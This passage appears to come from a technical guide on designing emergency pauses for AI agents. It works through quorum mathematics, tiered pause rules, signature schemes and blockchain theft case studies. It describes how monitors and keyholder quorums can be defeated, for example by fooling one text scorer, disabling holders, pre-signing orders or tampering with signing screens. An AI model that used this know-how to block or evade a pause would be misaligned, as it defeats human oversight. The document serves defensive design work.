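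A one-of-two rule, under which either sensor can trigger a shutdown, suits a plant where a missed danger is far worse than a needless shutdown, while a two-of-two rule, under which both must agree, suits a plant where the needless shutdown is far worse. A two-of-three rule makes both errors less likely than a single sensor does, but it requires two more sensors. Whether the voters are sensors or people, raising the quorum without adding voters reduces needless stops but increases missed dangers. Raising the quorum and adding voters can reduce both.

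AgentCity's text check triggers a freeze only when both of its scorers agree. Ruan and Zhang chose this rule so that one compromised scorer could not cause false freezes. However, an attacker can prevent a freeze by fooling just one scorer, although the limits on tool calls and messages would still apply.

The wholesaler could instead use three monitors with separate data sources. One would measure hourly spending at the payment service, another would compare the agents' prices with a second price feed, and the third would compare open orders with free warehouse space. Any one of them would phone the keyholders, and any two together would pause the agents briefly without waiting for an answer. If all three relied on the faulty price feed from the running example, they could fail together, and requiring two to agree would then give no extra protection.

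### How many keyholders must agree

For keyholders, let n be their number and k the quorum. Let a be the chance that a given holder is reachable and ready to act in an emergency. Let w be the chance that, at some time in a year, the same holder is wrongly willing to order a pause. If the holders act independently, the chance that at least k of them can act in an emergency is

P(pause possible) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

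where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. The chance of a wrongful pause in a given year follows from the same formula with w in place of a:

P(wrongful pause) = Σ C(n, i) wⁱ (1 − w)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n.

Suppose a is 0.8 and w is 0.02 for each of the wholesaler's five holders. A quorum of two cannot act if no holder is reachable (probability 0.2⁵) or if only one is (probability 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴). These probabilities add up to 0.67%, so the quorum can act in 99.3% of emergencies.

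| Quorum | Emergencies in which it can act | Years with a wrongful pause | Holders an attacker must disable to block a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 9.6% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.38% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.008% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.00008% | 2 |

Requiring two approvals instead of one cuts wrongful pauses by a factor of 25 and lowers availability by less than one percentage point. Requiring a third cuts wrongful pauses by a further factor of about 50, but the wholesaler then fails to assemble a quorum in one emergency out of 17. If a pause needed four approvals, which the wholesaler requires only for a restart, it would fail to assemble a quorum in more than a quarter of emergencies.

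The figures for wrongful pauses are probably too high for quorums above one if the holders' errors are unrelated, because two holders who each make a mistake in the same year will seldom do so on the same night. This reasoning does not apply to holders who conspire, since they can agree to act on the same night.

The last column is the smallest number of holders an attacker must disable to prevent a pause. If an attacker disables b of the n holders, the remaining n − b cannot reach the quorum when n − b is less than k. The smallest such b is n − k + 1. Forcing a pause requires control of k holders, so the two numbers always add up to n + 1. With five holders, raising k by one therefore lets an attacker prevent a pause by disabling one fewer holder. Disabling a holder may also be much easier than controlling one, since a dead phone battery is enough to do it. Key theft needs separate protections.

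The count applies to every kind of vote, including those of the human panel in AgentCity. Ruan and Zhang suggest that each of seven members deposit a seventh of the job's value, and calculate that bribing five would then cost at least 71% of that value. By the same reasoning, bribing three members would block any decision that needed five votes, and would cost only 43%.

Adding holders can reduce both missed emergencies and wrongful pauses. With seven holders and a quorum of three, the firm could act in 99.5% of emergencies and would suffer a wrongful pause in 0.03% of years, both better than with two of five. An attacker would have to control three holders to force a pause and disable five to block one. However, the firm would have to find, train and equip two more people, and the formula assumes that they would be as reliable as the first five.

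### The cost of waiting for each approval

A quorum that can act may still act late. Assume that each holder takes 20 minutes on average to reply and that the reply times follow an exponential distribution. In this distribution, the time someone has already taken says nothing about how much longer they will need. With five holders considering the alarm, the first reply comes after 20/5 = 4 minutes on average. Four holders then remain, so the next takes another 20/4 = 5 minutes, and the third 20/3 = 6.7 minutes more. In general, the average wait for k approvals is

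20 × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)) minutes.

The first, second and third approvals therefore arrive after 4, 9 and 15.7 minutes on average. The wholesaler loses about $33,000 a minute, so these waits cost about $133,000, $300,000 and $522,000. In the running example, the second approval took 12 minutes, a little longer than average.

These waits assume that all five holders eventually reply. If each is reachable only 80% of the time, the average waits rise to about 5.4, 12.8 and 22.8 minutes, counting only the cases in which a quorum forms. The exponential assumption is also crude, because holders who are awake may all answer within two minutes while sleeping holders may not answer until morning. A few unannounced test calls at night would give the wholesaler better figures than a formula.

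### The cheapest quorum

The designer can now add up the expected cost of each quorum per year. Let e be the number of emergencies a year, L the loss while the holders reply, F the loss if no quorum forms, and W the cost of a wrongful pause. The expected cost is

e × L + e × P(no quorum) × F + P(wrongful pause) × W.

This example assumes one emergency every ten years, so e is 0.1, and sets F at $10 million, the cost of five more hours of runaway ordering. For a quorum of two and a wrongful pause that costs $3 million, the three terms are 0.1 × $300,000 = $30,000; 0.1 × 0.00672 × $10 million = $6,720; and 0.00384 × $3 million ≈ $11,500. The total is about $48,000 a year. The other combinations are below.

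| Quorum | Waiting | No quorum | Total if W is $100,000 | Total if W is $3 million | Total if W is $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | $13,300 | $300 | **$23,300** | $302,000 | $2,896,000 |
| 2 of 5 | $30,000 | $6,700 | $37,100 | **$48,200** | $152,000 |
| 3 of 5 | $52,200 | $57,900 | $110,200 | $110,400 | **$112,500** |

Requiring one approval is cheapest if a wrongful pause costs $100,000, two if it costs $3 million, and three if it costs $30 million. The cheapest quorum rises from one to two at about $250,000 and from two to three at about $19.5 million. The longer waits for holders who are sometimes unreachable do not change the cheapest quorum in any of the three columns.

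With the wholesaler's 24-hour timelock, W is at least $1.2 million. That is well inside the range where two approvals are cheapest, so the placeholder of two out of five is reasonable. If the firm could lift a needless pause after two hours, the pause would cost $100,000, and the firm should let a single holder order one. The right quorum for pausing therefore depends on the rule for restarting, so the designer has to set them together.

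The result favoring three approvals is the weakest of these, because it depends on how long a failure continues when no quorum forms. If the failure ran through a three-day weekend, F would be $144 million. Even with W at $30 million, a quorum of three would then cost about $889,000 a year, against $242,000 for a quorum of two. At that value of W, two approvals become cheaper than three once a failure without a quorum would last about nine hours. A firm that wants a high quorum should first make sure something else, such as an automatic pause, will stop the agents if the holders do not answer.

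### When keyholders fail together

All these figures depend on the assumption that the holders are reachable, and make mistakes, independently of one another. In practice, they are likely to have a lot in common.

If all five lived in one time zone, each might be reachable 95% of the time during the 16 waking hours and 50% of the time at night, which still averages 80%. But a quorum of two would now fail in about 6% of emergencies instead of 0.7%, and almost all the failures would happen at night. An alarm at 02:10 would fail to reach a quorum nearly one time in five. The engineer in another time zone therefore adds more protection than a sixth holder in the same time zone as the other five.

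A shared chat system also limits how often a quorum can act. If it were down in 5% of emergencies and the holders had no other way to confer, a quorum could act in at most 95% of emergencies, however many holders the firm appointed. The true limit could be lower, because the agent causing an emergency may also have brought down the chat system.

An employer shared by most of the holders can cause either error, a blocked pause or a wrongful one. A chief executive who wants the agents to keep running could tell all four employees among the holders not to approve a pause, which is the number needed to block one under a two-of-five rule. The executive could also order two employees to approve a pause for improper reasons. The outside auditor's key would not prevent either order from working. If the firm made the auditor's approval compulsory, employees could not order a wrongful pause on their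 own, but the auditor could block any pause by not answering. That would be too dangerous in the first hour. Compulsory approval makes more sense for extending a pause already in force.

A convincing false alarm can mislead all the holders at once. Suppose that once every ten years a broken monitor showed a disaster so clearly that anyone would approve a pause. The yearly chance of a needless pause would then be about 10% under any of the quorums, instead of 0.38% for a quorum of two. A quorum protects against one mistaken, malicious or frightened person, but protecting against a false reading requires a second source of data. At least one holder should therefore be able to check the bank's figures without using the firm's own dashboard.

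### Tiered rules

The wholesaler can let one holder order a short or narrow pause and require more approvals for a long or wide one. The quorum that minimizes its losses depends on how much a wrongful pause would cost, which depends on the pause's scope and duration.

Some blockchains already respond to emergencies in stages. Elem and Talmon describe how, after a 2025 theft from the Cetus exchange on the Sui network, a delegated body froze $162 million in stolen assets, and a wider vote on recovering them followed. In their data on 705 exploits, narrow interventions contained the damage at least as often as broad ones. This supports giving quick access to narrow pauses, but responders may have chosen them mainly when they already knew the cause, which the wholesaler's keyholders don't know at 02:10.

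For that reason the wholesaler's lowest tier for people limits the duration more than the scope. A possible set of rules is this:

| Order | Approval needed | Cost if needless |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one agent for up to an hour | Any one monitor | About $170 |
| Pause all 300 agents for up to an hour | Any two of three monitors, or any one keyholder | About $50,000 |
| Pause all 300 agents until a restart vote | Any two of five keyholders | At least $1.2 million |
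| Pause a model for all customers | Three or more of the provider's own keyholders | Perhaps $30 million or more |

Under these rules, the holder who answers first can stop the ordering after four minutes on average instead of nine, which saves about $167,000 per emergency. The others then have an hour to review the evidence and decide whether to confirm the pause. If nobody does, it lapses and the agents resume without the 24-hour timelock. A needless pause by one holder therefore costs $50,000 instead of $1.2 million.

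The tiered rule's weak point is that a lapsed pause could restart agents that are still faulty. With the assumed reply times and an 80% chance of reaching each holder, about 1% of emergencies would get no second approval within the hour. If each such case costs $10 million, the tiered rule costs about $33,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for a plain two-of-five rule. This saving is small enough that a different assumption could reverse it. It grows if the monitors still signal danger at the end of the hour and the firm lets that signal extend the pause until a second keyholder answers.

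## Weigh speed against concentrated power using blockchain pauses

The wholesaler's choice of quorum depends on reply times that its designer assumed. Blockchains publicly record the times of both a theft and any pause that follows. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 in which blockchain users lost money. In 104 of them, such as frauds by a project's own developers, no emergency power could have helped. In the other 601, a pause or freeze was at least technically possible, and someone used one in 130. They checked the timing, the people responsible and the outcome in detail for 52 cases.

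The 601 incidents cost $9.6 billion, and fewer than 50 of them account for about 80% of that sum. A pause therefore provides most of its value in rare disasters, and a firm that has had only small incidents cannot use them to estimate the cost of a large one. Elem and Talmon also say that the losses follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Their reported test result (p below 0.001) would ordinarily be evidence against that fit, but the losses are clearly concentrated whether or not they follow a power law.

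### A grid of scope and authority

Elem and Talmon place each emergency power on a grid with five levels of scope and three kinds of authority. The table below gives an example of each level, with the nearest equivalent at the wholesaler. Validators are the operators whose computers confirm a blockchain's transactions.

| Scope | Blockchain example | Nearest equivalent at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
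| Network | Validators stop a whole chain | The provider pauses a model for all its customers |
| Asset | The issuer of a digital dollar freezes $182 million of it | A halt on buying one product, whichever agent buys it |
| Protocol | A lending service pauses all its markets | A pause of all 300 agents |
| Module | A lending service stops forced sales of collateral but still accepts repayments | A halt on payments while agents still collect quotes |
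| Account | The Flow network restricts 1,060 addresses after a theft, under 0.01% of the total | A pause of one agent and its sub-agents |

The authority to pause a blockchain can rest with a key group, a council or a vote. A key group is a fixed set of keyholders, and a pause may need one of their signatures or several. A council has a written mandate, usually with limits and a duty to report afterwards. A vote may be open to everyone who holds the network's tokens, or it may require broad agreement among the network's validators.

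A key group and a council can use the same multi-signature wallet, so the number of signatures doesn't distinguish them. The wholesaler's five keyholders fall between the two. They are a fixed set, but they include an outside auditor and act under rules that limit what one keyholder can do alone.

### The expected-cost formula

To choose among these arrangements, Elem and Talmon add up what each would cost on average. For an arrangement m,

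expected cost(m) = C(m) + Σ P(h) × (T(m) × R(h) + B(m)),

where the sum runs over every kind of emergency h that might occur.

C(m) is the ongoing harm from concentrated power, which a network bears even if nobody ever uses the pause. P(h) is the probability of the emergency, T(m) is the time the arrangement needs to contain it, and R(h) is the damage per hour until it is contained. B(m) is the disruption the pause causes to people who had nothing to do with the emergency.

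At the wholesaler, P(h) is 0.1 a year and R(h) is $2 million an hour. The estimate for B(m) comes from the 37-hour halt in the running example, which cost about $1.9 million. If a key group contains the failure in 30 minutes, a council in 75 minutes and a vote in 72 hours, the yearly costs, excluding C(m), are as follows.

| Authority | Containment time | Loss per emergency | Disruption per emergency | Expected cost per year |
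|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key group | 30 minutes | $1 million | $1.9 million | $290,000 |
| Council | 75 minutes | $2.5 million | $1.9 million | $440,000 |
| Vote | 72 hours | $144 million | $1.9 million | $14.6 million |

The council is the better choice only if it lowers the yearly cost of concentrated power by more than $150,000. A vote would have to lower that cost by more than $14.3 million, which is hard to imagine for a firm of this kind.

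C(m) is the weak point because it decides the result and nobody knows how to measure it. To estimate it for a blockchain, Elem and Talmon multiply the network's market value by a discount for concentrated power and by 1 − s, where s is the average tone of public comments on a scale from −1 to 1. They ran 271 posts through software that scores words as positive or negative and got an s of +0.028, which is almost neutral. They take this as support for the formula, but the posts only show how some users felt, and no data link those feelings to a network's value. Elsewhere they describe C(m) and B(m) as aids to thinking that a designer cannot estimate with much confidence, which seems the right way to use them.

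Two of the formula's simplifications also matter for the wholesaler. The wholesaler loses $50,000 for every hour its agents are idle, so a three-hour pause is three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. The formula instead treats disruption as a single shock, on the grounds that it doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the pause. The formula also assumes that damage continues at a constant rate. If the bank refused further payments once the agents had spent $20 million, the loss would end after ten hours, and a 72-hour vote would cost $20 million instead of $144 million, though it would still be by far the worst choice.

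### The missing cost of wrongful pauses

The formula has no term for wrongful pauses. C(m) covers part of the problem, because investors may pay less for a network if they fear that its keyholders will abuse their power. But it is a poor measure of the risk of honest mistakes, which depends on how many people have to agree and how good their information is.

In October 2025 an automatic failsafe halted all of dYdX Chain, a blockchain for trading. Its developers had built the failsafe to act when collateral ran short, but a failed transfer triggered it while the chain was solvent, according to dYdX's *October 2025* (2025). The halt also stopped price updates and forced sales of collateral. The chain resumed only when enough validators had installed a patch, and some markets then ran briefly on old prices because part of the price service had not restarted.

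A designer can add the missing term by multiplying the yearly chance of a wrongful pause by its cost. If a wrongful pause costs the wholesaler $3 million, a council must lower that yearly chance by five percentage points to make up for its slowness. A reduction that large is plausible if the council replaces a rule that lets any one person order a long pause. It is not plausible if the council replaces the wholesaler's two-of-five rule, because the chance under that rule is already below half a percent.

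### Containment times

In the 52 cases, the median containment time was about 30 minutes for key groups and 60 to 90 minutes for councils. Votes took days to weeks. The Gnosis network, for example, needed about 30 days for a software change that recovered $9.4 million. Some of this delay can be built into the voting system. The Cardano blockchain puts approved changes into effect only at the boundary between two five-day periods (Talmon and Elem, 2026, *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*).

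These figures are measured from the first credible alert. At the wholesaler that would be 02:10, so they leave out the ten minutes and $333,000 that came before it. The pause there took effect 13 minutes after the alarm, which is quick by blockchain standards, and the designer should test whether the firm could act that fast.

A median also doesn't show how slow some pauses are. Resolv, which issues a digital dollar, paused about three hours after an attack, and Four Pillars reports that Resolv's keyholders spent about one of those hours gathering signatures. At the wholesaler's rate of loss, that hour would cost $2 million. A key group may therefore be slow to act, especially if the keyholders have never practised signing at short notice.

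### Why the success rates do not rank the methods

Elem and Talmon also report average success rates of 38.0% for key groups, 54.4% for councils and 87.8% for votes. These figures can't establish that voting, the slowest method, works best.

The three rates come from 38, 9 and 5 cases. Each rate is an average of the percentages given to individual cases, so 38.0% does not mean that key groups succeeded in 38 cases out of 100. The five votes scored 100%, 73%, 100%, 66% and 100%, which average 87.8%. A sixth vote that saved nothing would have lowered that average to about 73%.

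The Cetus theft's score of 73 matches the share of the stolen $220 million that validators had frozen before the vote. The vote was therefore scored for containment that a smaller group had already achieved. The Gnosis vote, which scored 100, also followed an earlier freeze.

Selection probably widens the gap, because people vote on recovery when there is still something to recover. Thefts that took everything at once are therefore unlikely to appear among the votes. Key groups act first, so they face those thefts too. Some attackers borrow, manipulate a price and repay the loan within a single transaction, which leaves no time for anyone to step in.

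Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the votes mostly concern recovery, but still recommend councils as the best compromise, partly because of the 54.4%. From nine cases, with no adjustment for the type of attack, we can conclude that a council can respond in about an hour, but not that it contains more damage than a key group would have in the same emergency. The wholesaler can learn from the votes that a slow, broad decision can work well once a fast one has stopped the losses. For example, its full board could decide the next day which suppliers to compensate.

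### Narrow and broad pauses

Pauses of an account or module had an average success of 43.5% and a median containment time of 90 minutes, compared with 40.4% and 114 minutes for pauses of a whole protocol or network. Median success was much lower, at 25.8% for the narrow pauses and 10.0% for the broad ones, because a few interventions saved nearly everything and many saved little.

Elem and Talmon had no direct data on how much disruption the narrow pauses avoided, so their figures use scope as a stand-in. An individual case gives a better idea of the benefit. In April 2026 Money On Chain, which issues digital coins, found a critical flaw in the system that supplies its prices. It stopped the creation and redemption of two coins, but customers could still transfer them or trade them elsewhere. According to Money On Chain's *Panic Button Activation Incident Report* (2026), nobody had exploited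 the flaw and no funds were lost. The narrow pause was safe because the company knew exactly where the flaw was.

A narrow pause can also be bypassed. After a theft in November 2025, the blockchain company Sonic Labs froze the addresses of suspected attackers within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the money was lost because the attacker had signed permissions that let an unfrozen address move it. Pausing a purchasing agent would leave the same gap if the agent had authorised a sub-agent to spend from its budget.

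### The BNB Chain halt

The October 2022 halt of BNB Chain, a network that the crypto exchange Binance helped to start, shows how much a broad pause can save and how many people it can affect. On October 6, an attacker used a forged proof to make the network's bridge, a tool for moving tokens between blockchains, issue 2 million new tokens worth about $570 million.

Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, announced that all validators had been asked to suspend the chain (Fortune, 2022). The network had no common switch, so its team contacted the 26 active validators one by one across different time zones, which delayed the response (BNB Chain, 2022). BNB Chain's *A Decentralized Response* (2022) gives the response time as about five hours. The grid nevertheless lists the halt under key groups, whose median is 30 minutes.

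The halt kept most of the stolen money from leaving BNB Chain. *BNB Chain's Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained*, by the blockchain analytics firm Nansen, estimates that about $137 million reached other chains and the rest stayed frozen. But the halt also stopped every other transaction on the network, including those of people who had never used the bridge. Rekt's *BNB Bridge* reports that the pause lasted about eight hours, during which users could not reach their own funds, even to protect a loan. The security firm OpenZeppelin had to suspend part of its own service. BNB Chain's claim that no users were affected may be true of the theft, but it ignores these effects of the halt.

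Validators later installed software that kept the stolen tokens in the attacker's address. If they had been able to freeze an address from the start, they might not have needed to stop the whole chain. They would still have had to find the right address quickly, because the attacker was already using the tokens as security for loans.

The formula also assumes a constant rate of damage, which may not hold here. The first forged withdrawal was at 18:26 UTC, and within about ten minutes the attacker had borrowed almost $150 million in other currencies. The attacker then sent that money to other chains in transfers of $5 million or less, and made a second forged withdrawal at 20:43. If the $137 million had left evenly over the three hours before the network announced the halt, a pause after 30 minutes would have limited the loss to about $23 million. The transfers may have been much faster at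 the start, in which case the same pause would have saved less. A designer who expects such a burst should delay outgoing payments, because even a quick group of keyholders may act too late.

### Liqwid's one-person switch and four-signature guardian

Liqwid, a lending service on Cardano, had the same kind of fault as the wholesaler. On January 10, 2024, its price feed showed a coin meant to be worth $1 at $0.001, and then at $8. Liqwid concluded that in such a case, someone would have to decide within 5 to 15 minutes whether to halt.

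The company already had a "Pause Guardian", a wallet that can stop the service with four signatures. In March 2024, its users approved the company's proposal to add a kill switch that lets any one member of its core team stop all markets. The system records who used the switch and when, and alerts the team when someone activates it or lifts the halt. If the person who would use the switch is unavailable or has lost access, four others can still use the guardian.

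The core team controls both mechanisms, so they are less independent than they look. If the company's managers wanted to keep the markets open through a fault, they could pressure the people behind either one. Elem and Talmon count the guardian as a council, but by Liqwid's description it is closer to a second key group. The proposal also sets no time limit on a halt by one person. The wholesaler's tiers address both problems, because one keyholder's pause lapses after an hour and an outside auditor is among those who can extend it.

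Liqwid combined the switch with limits on prices. The service replaces any price above a cap or below a floor with that cap or floor, and restricts how far a price can move within a minute or two. The wholesaler could apply similar limits before its agents see a price. If the faulty data at 02:00 had been far outside the normal range, these limits would have prevented the runaway ordering without anyone having to wake up. A fault that stayed within the limits would still require a pause.

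### What carries over to AI agents

Pausing a smart contract takes effect throughout its network, but not on other networks. The lending service Aave runs on 19 networks, with a separate emergency wallet on each, so a pause on one does not affect the others. Similarly, halting BNB Chain could not recover the money that had already moved to other chains.

The wholesaler's pause also has to reach beyond its own systems. If the firm has no arrangement with its bank, model provider and suppliers, its staff will have to call them one by one, as BNB Chain's team called the validators. An AI pause within a single company's systems can be very fast, as OpenAI's 35 seconds suggest. Key groups probably spend most of their 30 minutes noticing the problem, conferring and signing. The wholesaler's keyholders should have to do the same, so 30 minutes is a reasonable first guess for them until the firm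 has results from its own drills.

Blockchains and AI agents differ more in how visible their failures are. Anyone can read a public blockchain, which is how Nansen could reconstruct the BNB theft minute by minute. An agent that copies customer files or inserts a flaw into a program may leave no obvious sign and trigger no alert. Even with a public record, no one detected the 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin network for six days. Six days of runaway ordering would cost the wholesaler $288 million, while the choice between a council and a key group changes the loss by $1.5 million. When a failure is hard to see, better monitoring helps far more than a faster vote among keyholders.

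Many harms that agents can cause also have no market price. The formula still helps if the designer measures the damage in units other than money. An agent that leaks 1,000 patient records a minute would leak 45,000 more during the extra 45 minutes that a council needs. A hospital can weigh that number against the risk of a needless halt without putting a price on a record, but it has to use judgement because, unlike the wholesaler, it cannot calculate the answer.

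C(m), the cost of concentrated power, changes the most. People choose a blockchain partly because no one controls it, so letting a small group pause it may reduce its value. The wholesaler's customers already expect the firm to control its own agents and may well prefer that someone can stop them. Elem and Talmon similarly expect that the power to intervene might raise the value of blockchains that serve regulated businesses. C(m) is therefore probably small for the wholesaler's own agents, and the main reason to require a second approval is the risk of a wrongful pause. A model provider that can halt thousands of customers' agents is closer to BNB Chain, because those customers bear the disruption and have no say in the decision.

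## Protect the keys and the approvals

A quorum works only if each approval comes from a different keyholder who knows what they are approving. An attacker who steals keys, or tricks keyholders into signing the wrong order, can pause or restart the wholesaler's agents under any quorum. The services that enforce a pause therefore need a way to check each approval, and the keyholders need a way to check what they sign.

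### Three ways to enforce a quorum

A keyholder approves an order with a digital signature. This is a code that a device calculates from the text of the order and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the secret key. If someone changes even one character of the signed order, the check fails.

In the simplest method, each keyholder has a separate key. A verifier, a program at the payment service or another enforcement point, keeps a list of the five public keys. It checks each signature on an order against the list and counts how many different keyholders signed. The secret keys never leave the holders' devices, and the record shows who signed. The drawback is having to maintain the counting software and a current list at every enforcement point.

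A threshold signature uses one public key for the whole group. Each of the five devices holds a share of the matching secret key, and any two can jointly produce a signature without either ever having the full key. This suits a bank whose systems accept only one signature per instruction. In most such schemes the signature doesn't show which devices took part, so the firm has to record that separately.

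With secret sharing, the holders combine their shares to rebuild the key itself. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme for this in 1979, based on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

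- Holder 1 receives 10.
- Holder 2 receives 2, the remainder of 13.
- Holder 3 receives 5, the remainder of 16.

Holders 1 and 2 can find the slope of the line by subtracting holder 1's share from holder 2's. The result is 2 − 10 = −8, which becomes 3 when they add 11. They then subtract the slope from holder 1's share to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits a share of 10 with some slope. Real keys use a prime number with dozens of digits instead of 11, and a quorum of k holders uses a curve that k points determine.

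Rebuilding a key puts all of it on one machine. An attacker who controls that machine can copy the key and sign any order alone from then on. Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, adds that combining enough shares doesn't prove that different people reviewed the action.

The wholesaler should use separate signatures wherever a service can count them, a threshold signature where it can't, and secret sharing only for backups. If one central program counted the approvals and sent every service an order signed with its own key, anyone who took control of that program could pause or restart the agents without any keyholder's approval.

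### What a pause order must contain

A signature protects only what is written in the order, so the order has to include everything that matters. The table shows the order that the wholesaler's second keyholder signs during the runaway ordering.

| Field | Entry | Attack it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All 300 purchasing agents, all orders and payments | Narrowing the pause to one agent, or widening it to the firm's whole account |
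| Time of signing | 02:22 | Combining an old approval with a new one to make a quorum |
| Expiry | Do not accept after 03:22 | Holding back a signed order until it does more damage |
| Unique number | 0047 | Replaying the order, meaning that someone copies it and sends it again |
| Reason | Orders at forty times normal volume | Telling each keyholder a different story to collect approvals |

A service may accept the order only until it expires, but the pause continues after that. The verifier remembers each order's number until the order expires and rejects any repeat. A restart order needs the same fields, plus the number of the pause it lifts, so that nobody can use it to lift a later pause.

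The theft from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, shows why approvals should expire. An attacker took about $285 million on April 1, 2026, according to Four Pillars. Any two of Drift's five security council members could approve an administrative action, the same quorum that the wholesaler uses for a pause. The security company BlockSec reports that the attacker induced two members to sign harmful transactions in advance, then held the transactions until it was ready to use them. Solana transactions normally expire after about 90 seconds, but *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that these used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely.

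Approvals that expire too soon can cause a missed pause. If each keyholder takes 20 minutes on average to reply, the second approval comes more than 15 minutes after the first in about 5% of emergencies, even if all the keyholders eventually reply. With a one-hour limit, the second approval would almost never come too late. An hour is also how long one keyholder can pause the agents alone.

The signer's device writes the time on an order, so someone with a stolen key can enter a false one. The verifier therefore needs its own reliable clock and its own record of used numbers.

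### The EP-QUORUM draft

EP-QUORUM is a proposed set of rules for checking such approvals when several people must agree before an agent does something risky, such as making an irreversible payment. Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol submitted it as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The version of September 6, 2026, expires in March 2027.

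Under the draft, a policy lists the eligible approvers and their roles, and sets the number who must agree. Each approver receives a fresh request and signs it on a personal device. Before the action goes ahead, the program that will carry it out checks that

- every signature is valid and covers exactly this action
- every approver is on the list for this action
- no person has approved twice or approved their own request
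- no two approvals use the same device key, even under different names
- enough people have approved, all within a set window, by default 15 minutes from the first approval.

If any check fails, the program refuses to act. It runs every check itself, even if the program that collected the approvals has already done so, because an attacker may control that other program. Schrock acknowledges that the rules can't stop approvers who conspire, or one person registered under several identities.

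The draft is still changing in important ways. Earlier versions claimed to prove the order of approvals, but someone could prepare all the linked texts in advance and have the approvers sign them in reverse. In the September version, each approver signs a code calculated from the previous person's completed signature. The wholesaler could use this to require the engineer to confirm the repair before anyone else approves a restart. Schrock does not claim a formal proof of the new method, and the three programs that test the rules come from the same team.

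Refusing by default suits a restart but can be dangerous for a pause. Suppose three of the wholesaler's keyholders sign, and one device produces a damaged signature. Under the draft, that signature invalidates the whole set, even though the other two are enough for a quorum. The draft also requires the collecting program to reject bad signatures as they arrive, which would normally prevent this, but that program may be faulty during an emergency. When the order is a pause, the verifier should ignore the damaged signature and count the others. A forged order would still fail because it would lack two valid signatures.

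If the verifier crashes or loses its list of keys, the service should refuse the agents' requests, as OpenAI's engines do when Control Room fails. An hour of needless refusal costs the wholesaler far less than an hour of runaway ordering.

### Quorums that attackers captured

Investigators blamed North Korean state hackers for the thefts from Ronin in 2022, Radiant Capital in 2024 and Bybit in 2025. Few attackers have such resources, but the thieves often got in by ordinary means, such as an infected document or a permission that nobody had cancelled.

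Ronin's bridge released money when five of nine validators signed. Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, ran four of the nine, and attackers gained control of all four after deceiving one employee. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to a separate organisation, Axie DAO. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf in November 2021, when the network was overloaded. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attackers used it the following March. It let them make withdrawals that were supposed to need two organisations by controlling only one.

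The wholesaler should therefore count the people who can make each key sign, as well as the keys. If one IT administrator can reset the devices of all four employees who hold keys, that administrator effectively has four approvals, enough for a restart.

After the theft, Ronin raised its threshold from five of nine signatures to eight. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says the original threshold was five because some validators had fallen behind or stopped updating. Under the new threshold, any two failed validators can block a withdrawal, whereas it previously took five. That risk is reasonable for protecting money but too high for a pause.

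A pause failed to protect Radiant, a lending service that ran on several blockchains. On October 16, 2024, attackers who had infected the devices of at least three developers emptied its markets on one network, Arbitrum. The security company Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack* reports that 22 seconds later, an automatic system paused the lending pool on another network, BNB Chain. Eighty seconds after that, the attackers took about $18 million from the paused pool. The pause had stopped normal lending, but the attackers could still use the captured signatures to replace the pool's software.

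Accounts of the timing differ. Elem and Talmon put the start at 15:46 UTC, containment at 17:40 and the removal of the compromised signers at 22:10. Hacken dates the first theft to 17:09 and the removal to 4 hours and 27 minutes later. Hacken's times for the theft and the pauses refer to individual transactions, so they are probably more reliable. In both accounts, the captured keys stayed valid for more than four hours after the attack began. Hacken argues that removing those signers automatically could have saved the $18 million. But Hacken sells a product that does this, and the system would have had less than two minutes to identify the compromised signers.

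The wholesaler would have an equivalent weakness if an administrator account could replace the verifier's software or edit its list of keys. Whoever controlled that account could lift a pause without a restart vote. Changes to the software or the key list should need the same four approvals and 24-hour timelock as a restart.

### What the screen shows and what the device signs

Bybit, a crypto exchange, lost more than $1.4 billion on February 21, 2025, from a wallet that required three signatures. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) traces the theft to altered code in the web page of Safe, the service through which the signers approved transfers. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's laptop, then hijacked tokens from logged-in sessions to get past the multi-factor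 login.

The page worked normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the code sent the signing device a different order that would give the attackers control of the wallet. It then restored the text of the original transfer on the record, so the next signer probably saw a routine transfer too. All three signatures were genuine, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the contracts that counted them.

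A careful signer might have noticed the switch, because some signing devices display the order they are about to sign even if the computer shows a different one. But much of this order was unreadable code, and the most important difference was one value that had changed from 0 to 1. Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had signed a similar order with the same value the month before, so the change might not have looked suspicious.

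More careful checking does not necessarily solve the problem. Radiant's developers simulated transactions and checked their contents before signing, according to a company statement in The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*. Their screens still showed harmless transactions while the devices signed malicious ones. The malware responsible had arrived in a file from someone posing as a former contractor.

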